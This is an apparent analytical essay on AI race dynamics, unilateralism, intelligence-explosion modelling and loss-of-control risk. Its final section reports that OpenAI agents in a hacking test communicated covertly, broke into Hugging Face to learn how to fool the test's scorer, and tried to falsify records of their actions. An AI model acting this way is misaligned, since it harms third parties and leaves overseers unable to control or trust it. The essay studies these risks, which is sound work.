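Amodei wants to slow down but opposes stopping, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through tighter controls on chip exports. It cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that safety depends on who leads. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for US reference models. This is evidence about misuse, and it does little to show whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a system. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the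 controls, because it competes with these developers.

The most common argument in Washington is that halting AI development in the United States alone would give China the advantage. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei agrees that the United States should not pause alone. He rates the chance of China joining a global pause as "very low" but thinks it is worth trying for one.

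This argument is strong against an open-ended halt and weaker against smaller steps. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would fall behind by at most the length of this trial pause, though even that matters among US companies that are only months apart. Ordinary safety rules would set a developer back even less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates their effect on the race at 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power.

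### Three barriers to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. They still argue for mutual restraint, on the grounds that war, loss of control or the concentration of power at home could keep a state from benefiting.

If superintelligence can disable a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. It could instead steal the technology, which would erase the leader's advantage. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid attack or theft. The rival might not have noticed what is at stake, but then it is not racing and there is no need to race against it. The leader might hide its project, though the project's size makes this hard. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, which means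 it is close behind and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this, and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

A state that avoids war still has to control the system it builds. It can gain a decisive advantage only if the system improves faster than rivals can respond, but improvement that fast also leaves researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. If the state gains that advantage and keeps control, whoever commands the system can overpower domestic opponents as easily as foreign armies, so a democracy that wins the race could lose its democratic government.

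Racing can still be rational despite these barriers, as Katzke and Futerman show. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk.

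The example leaves out the risk of war. Suppose racing also brings a 15 percent chance of a war that is just as bad. The risk from racing is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, and the government should hold back. Its choice depends just as much on how bad it considers each outcome. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, but Chinese domination would be only a third as bad as loss of control. Holding back then has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), equivalent to an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. That is better than the 10 percent chance from racing, even with no risk of war. Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad foreign domination would be compared with human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position when discussing the first atomic test, which some thought might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would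 be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

### Does winning bring domination?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assign to two states, then revises them in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Payoff to a state | Advocate's view | After adding the risks | After doubting domination | After adding gains from cooperation |
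|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Racing adds the risks of takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI to seize power, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that all do what their users ask. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these. Racing also weakens safety research. Many safety tests are meant to show when a developer should stop, so they are of little use to one that cannot stop without falling behind. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so they can do less with its help.

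Adding these risks makes a mutual race worse but leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still has a payoff of 4. This payoff arguably should have fallen too, since a state racing alone would run many of the same risks. In the table, it falls only once Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner can dominate. A state whose AI is at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can also catch up cheaply by training on the leader's outputs or stealing its model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level would stop the best-resourced states, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. A very rapid takeoff could open up a wide gap before anyone responded, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it would not dominate anyone.

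When the payoff for racing alone falls to 3, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. The gains from cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, then turn the game into a trust dilemma.

These two critiques of racing depend on opposite premises. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires superintelligence to be decisive, since a rival would hardly start a war over a modest advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's requires it to be less decisive than advocates of racing think. Together they create a problem for advocates either way, except where a government expects AI to bring a large advantage that rivals can later overcome. Anthropic holds something like this view and describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line. Neither critique fully answers it, but a country that can recover from falling behind can also accept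 a few months' delay for safety.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the length of the lead. If a few months are decisive, a leader can safely give up time only if it is much further ahead than that, which is why the plan calls for a two-year lead. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States would first have to widen it. Trying to do so may make a later deal harder. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, see both sides of the American debate about slowing down as trying to contain China.

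Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that believing in a race can start one. In 2025 they thought that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. In May 2026 Anthropic noted that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, so at least the evidence from open-weight models has weakened.

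### One failure among many developers

An uncontrolled system can harm people outside the company that built it. In July's incident, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers. A global catastrophe would harm even the most careful developer, so each developer has to worry about the chance that any of them fails.

If each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

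1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent with five developers and 40 percent with ten. If one of the five eliminates its own risk, it still faces an 18.5 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by the other four, so its caution removes less than a fifth of the danger.

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar training methods, hire from each other and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so a hidden flaw in one system may also be present in the others. In the next table, each developer always has a 5 percent chance of failure, but the correlation between failures varies.

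| How failures are linked | One developer | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% chance of a shared flaw, which makes each fail with probability 25% | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw, which makes each fail with probability 50% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All fail or none does | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between developers' failures lowers the total risk and changes the best way to reduce it. If failures are independent, persuading one of five developers to drop out lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. If there is instead a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes each developer fail half the time, persuading one to drop out lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, and finding the flaw reduces it far more than having fewer developers.

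A race can also raise every developer's risk at once. If competition raises p from 5 to 10 percent, five independent developers have a 41 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Developers also take the risk repeatedly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a catastrophe could come long after the first AGI, from later and more powerful systems. If each new model carries an independent risk of only 1 percent, five developers that each build ten models have a 39 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

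Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that misalignment and misuse may be negatively correlated, because an AI that reliably obeys its users also obeys malicious ones. Ruling out one may therefore make the other more likely.

### How large researchers think the risk is

The 5 percent in these calculations is only an illustration. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences for their estimates. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. The larger survey that Roussel and colleagues used had a similar result.

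Alexander cites the survey result against the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products, since most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The result is good evidence against that suspicion but weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and people who worry about the subject may be more willing to answer. The survey also predates the systems of 2026, and Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher now.

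The question covers every developer and every cause, so the answers are not estimates of p. If five independent, equally risky developers together created a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, each would pose a risk of about 2 percent. A company can therefore consider its own project fairly safe and still agree with the typical researcher about the danger to the world.

### The most optimistic developer decides

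The survey also shows that informed people disagree widely. Their disagreement is dangerous when any one of them can act alone, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each launch a project that affects everyone. Each member estimates the project's value to the world and launches it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the member who overestimates the value most decides for the whole group, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

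Suppose the project's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that somebody launches it is 50 percent with four members, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action. AI developers also want the prize, which makes a launch more likely.

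The three philosophers propose that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by taking a majority vote. With five members, the chance that a majority wrongly approves the project is 3 percent instead of 58 percent. People who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. If the values of possible projects are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four members is to act only on an estimate above 1. This reduces the chance of launching the bad project from 50 to 9 percent, while a project with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

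Scientists have sometimes held back as a group. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year. The history of the atomic bomb is less encouraging. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

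A vote among AI developers on whether to launch a project would be biased towards launching. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is dangerous may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote limited to those who can launch it leaves out many of the sceptics. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, whoever values it least can block it, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution.

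Critics reply that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that case. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have made unilateral action rarer than it should have been. These answers don't settle whether unilateral action has mostly been good in the past. But superintelligence could cause permanent harm, so a record of mostly good results from smaller risks offers little reassurance.

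If several capable rivals have considered a step and declined to take it, a developer can also treat their restraint as evidence that the step is a mistake. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explores how agents who update on each other's behaviour can reduce the problem. This requires developers to know that their rivals could have acted and chose not to, but companies often keep both facts secret.

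### Could a careful leader protect everyone?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that no developer can prevent another's failure. Amodei argues that well-made AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against systems that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Some evidence for this comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

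A stronger version of the idea calls for safety-minded companies to race ahead, use their lead to make their most powerful system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Scott Alexander wants to keep this option open as "plan C", a last resort. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, and after that a pause among the most safety-minded companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) objects that in practice plan C is the same as an openly domineering race for supremacy, because in both cases people who think they are the good side build the dangerous technology as fast as they can. The objection is especially strong when several companies each believe they are the careful one, because they then race each other and none has a lead it can use to make its system safe.

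Whether the plan reduces risk depends on how much safety the leader gives up to stay ahead. Suppose five independent developers each have a 5 percent risk of failure, and the leader's defences would stop half of the other four's failures. The defences cut the total risk from 23 to 14 percent, but if staying ahead raises the leader's own risk to 15 percent, the total returns to 23 percent. The defences also have to work on computers the leader does not own, and before the first carelessly built system appears. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

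## How automated research could shorten the time to react

A careful leader needs months to make its system safe, and rivals who want to slow down together need time to reach a deal. Both could have much less time than they expect if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.

Automated AI research would form a feedback loop. A developer runs many copies of its AI system as researchers, and they improve the software, for example by finding a training method that gets the same result with fewer calculations. The same chips can then run more copies, or better ones, which find the next improvement sooner. The loop needs no new chips, factories or power plants, so it could speed up without any construction that rivals and governments can see. Economists call it a software intelligence explosion when progress keeps accelerating while the chips and human staff stay the same.

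An intelligence explosion might not happen, because ideas get harder to find, though I. J. Good thought it was certain. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and they cannot make those gains twice. The loop accelerates only if each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs.

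### The model and a worked example

Let r be the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software performance is how much research the AI systems can do on a fixed set of chips, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. At r = 2, doubling cumulative research effort lets the systems do four times as much research on the same chips.

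To double performance once, a developer has to multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But the software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers get through that work twice as fast. Each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes three months. Each later doubling takes less time than the one before it if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

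| r | Factor | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3 weeks | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 months | 8 weeks | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3 months | 6 months | 14 months | 74 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. Taken literally, the model with r = 2 implies that performance would become infinite shortly after the tenth month. This is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model does not predict when.

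With r below 1, the loop eventually slows down, but it could first bring two or more years of unusually rapid progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, which means that efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. In the example with r = 0.8, the first six doublings are all faster than this.

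### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures effort by staff numbers, which grew about 2.4-fold a year at the leading companies. Efficiency is harder to measure. The computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, which alone would give an r of 1.36. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates from model training and estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

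Other researchers have based their estimates on different fields. Eth and Davidson (2025) gave a range in their work for Forethought, a research organisation, and Davidson and Houlden later made an estimate from computer vision. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made two estimates for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Tadepalli collects all of these estimates.

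| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

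Most of the central values are a little above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The uncertainty is larger than it looks in the table. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take less than 9 months at one end of Tadepalli's range and about 900 years at the other. All the estimates also describe research done by people with growing supplies of chips, while the question is what happens when AI does the research on a fixed supply.

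Most models of this kind treat research effort as a single quantity, including the one used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Tadepalli objects that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality, so that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks, and shows that an explosion requires both to grow fast enough.

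The tasks AI cannot do limit how much it can raise research productivity, because people still have to do them. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If no task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour makes research at most 10 times as productive. If tasks can partly substitute for each other, as in Tadepalli's central case, the limit is about 370 times. In both cases, the limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Learning more tasks is not enough on its own, because it spreads the same chips over more work.

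Tadepalli measures the growing share of tasks through METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That pace gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so the amount of work AI does per chip is more likely to be the bottleneck.

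An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. They are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows most slowly, but occurs in 85 percent of the fifth where it grows fastest. The companies have better data on this growth than anyone outside them, but publish little of it.

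### Whether chips would hold the loop back

Tadepalli's model leaves out one of the main objections to a software explosion. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method can use a great deal of computing power. Research could stall if they have many more ideas but no more chips to test them on.

Whether automated research can keep speeding up AI progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing chips, for instance through better design of small experiments, but if it is below 1, the lack of chips soon stops the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff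 and computing from 2014 to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers from the same data. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests an elasticity of 2.58 and no serious bottleneck. But the models were also growing, so an experiment at close to full size needed ever more computing power. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw calculations, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. In that case, extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

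The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and a weak measure of research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, in which about 10 percent of research and development computing went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. An error in the assumed ratio does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

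Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If many improvements work only on ever larger training runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have ideas it lacked the chips to use. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers may have found improvements of this kind because their stocks of chips were growing. With a fixed stock, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't need larger runs.

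Data could also be a limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data collections from the same years and trained small models on each pairing. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that was good at inventing designs but poor at improving data would miss most of the gains. However, the study's models were tiny by current standards, and an AI could be good at both.

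Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks to produce growth spurts. AI may speed up the parts of model development that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, until little room for improvement remains. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress then slows until AI learns to improve the next part. A spurt could still push a developer's AI past a dangerous level of capability before it ended.

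### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from AI companies, which report that AI already does much of their research work. At Anthropic, each engineer merged about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

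Progress does not rise in proportion to the amount of code written. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) derives a gain of more than 2 times from the figure for merged code, under standard economic assumptions. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

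Cunningham and colleagues compare these gains with what an explosion would require. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. A 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency raises the index by about 6.5 points. If r is about 1, the loop sustains itself once each extra point makes research about 15 percent (1/6.5) more productive. Even the fourfold gain at Anthropic falls short of this, because it came over a rise of 16 points, or 9 percent a point.

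By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining, and the 9 percent figure is generous because engineers' labour is only one input to research. But the figure is an average since early 2025, and the effect seems to be growing. If the fourfold gain had come over 9 points instead of 16, it would have reached the threshold.

The models still have clear weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, found that models were weak both at coming up with good ideas (taste) and at carrying them out. Poor taste matters for automated research because AI researchers working in a loop have to choose which ideas to build on. Benchmark questions also differ from the problems of training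 a real model, so good scores may not carry over to the work inside an AI company.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents the company's record of pretraining loss over time. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.69 means that the model on average gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half.

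According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks many rapid advances in pretraining itself could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

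Self-improvement could explain the steep line, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, using human ideas and chips it already had. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lends this explanation some support by noting that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but thinks this is unlikely, though possible.

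Loss is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that open-weight models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and both curves fall over time.

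The cause of faster progress on broader measures of capability is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the time that models began to reason at length before answering, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed at that point in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might then come from the same change in training methods, adopted later, and self-improvement would not be needed to explain it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well.

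In 2027, a company that is catching up should slow down again once it has used its backlog of ideas and idle chips, whereas a self-improving one should keep the new pace or exceed it. The record since February covers less than a year at one company, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could take over its own development, partly because they forecast different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the forecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Kwa used a simplified,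 eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that AI research would be 99 percent automated in about 2032.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel changed this forecast mainly because AI advanced so suddenly in mathematics.

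Ege Erdil, a co-author of the chess estimate of 0.83, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

AI's progress in mathematics is strong evidence that it can go from mediocre to superhuman in a field within months. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can easily check a proof, while the only sure way to test a new training method for large models may be to train a large model with it. Even so, the two forecasts lead to similar conclusions about preparation. The forecaster who expects the transition to take much longer still gives it a one in five chance of happening within about two years, which is high for an event that could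 leave little time to respond.

### What speed does to coordination

A lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when software improves faster. Suppose two developers automate their research in the same way and each first doubles the quality of its software in three months, but one starts three months earlier. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as good. How this gap changes afterward depends on r.

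| r | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | After the leader's tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 108 times |
| 1.2 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2 times | 1.15 times |

At r = 0.8 a three-month lead fades, so a developer could give it up for safety without losing much, but at r = 2 the lead might be the developer's most valuable asset. A government or company that expects a high r therefore has a stronger reason to race, and more to fear from a rival that breaks an agreement. The leader's advantage is smaller if followers can copy its work, which is harder when the leader keeps its best systems for internal use.

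Faster AI progress also weakens the main reason for rivals to keep their promises without an outside enforcer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain restraint if they notice cheating soon enough to respond. Three months of undetected cheating would give a firm only a small advantage when software doubles every 7.6 months, but it could decide the race late in an acceleration with r = 2.

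Developers and governments would also have fewer chances to learn from failures, because a lesson from one system might no longer apply to the system in use by the time anyone had acted on it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, people had time to study what had gone wrong before the models had changed much. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which is quick for an agreement between a government and six companies. In the last ten weeks of the example with r = 2, the software becomes almost 70 times as good, whereas at r = 0.8 it improves by about 11 percent in the same period.

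AI could speed up safety research too, and if it helped there as much as elsewhere, the number of lessons per doubling might not fall. But it may help less there. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Developers can easily check whether a training method is faster, but not whether a system has the goals they intended, particularly if the system can tell when people are testing it.

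Rivals also cannot count on seeing a fast takeoff early enough to negotiate about it. In the example, the first two doublings take 5.1 months at r = 2, 5.7 months at r = 1.2 and 6.6 months at r = 0.8. With measures as noisy as those of 2026, an outside observer could not tell these cases apart half a year after automation began. By then a developer at r = 2 would be less than five months from its tenth doubling, while one at r = 0.8 would be more than five years away.

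## How one system could get beyond recall

When software fails, somebody usually notices, shuts it down and restores an earlier version. A takeoff would be irreversible if an AI system removed those options before people used them. Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR, argued in August 2026 that this could happen step by step inside an AI company. Cotra had just helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, models that can run commands on a computer and work through long tasks. The attack is the best-documented evidence of how such a process could begin.

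### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest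 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. When OpenAI (2026) first announced the incident, it thought they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. But within about four hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the answers they already had would have passed. The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, and the investigators cannot rule out that they missed some of the falsification.

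The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running code on one Hugging Face machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also entered an application that a customer ran on Modal Labs' platform, but the platform itself was not affected. Early reports had counted Modal as a victim.

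More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group cheat. Some risked their own test results to run experiments that would be useful to the others. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

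Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion, but the attack also faded because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators. Hugging Face's defence did not cause this, and the investigators do not know why so many runs stopped at once.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report gives the dates of several earlier chances to catch the problem.

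| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training | An OpenAI team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service | OpenAI takes the service offline and tightens access, then resumes tests on 7 July |
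| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and announces it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alarm goes off and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
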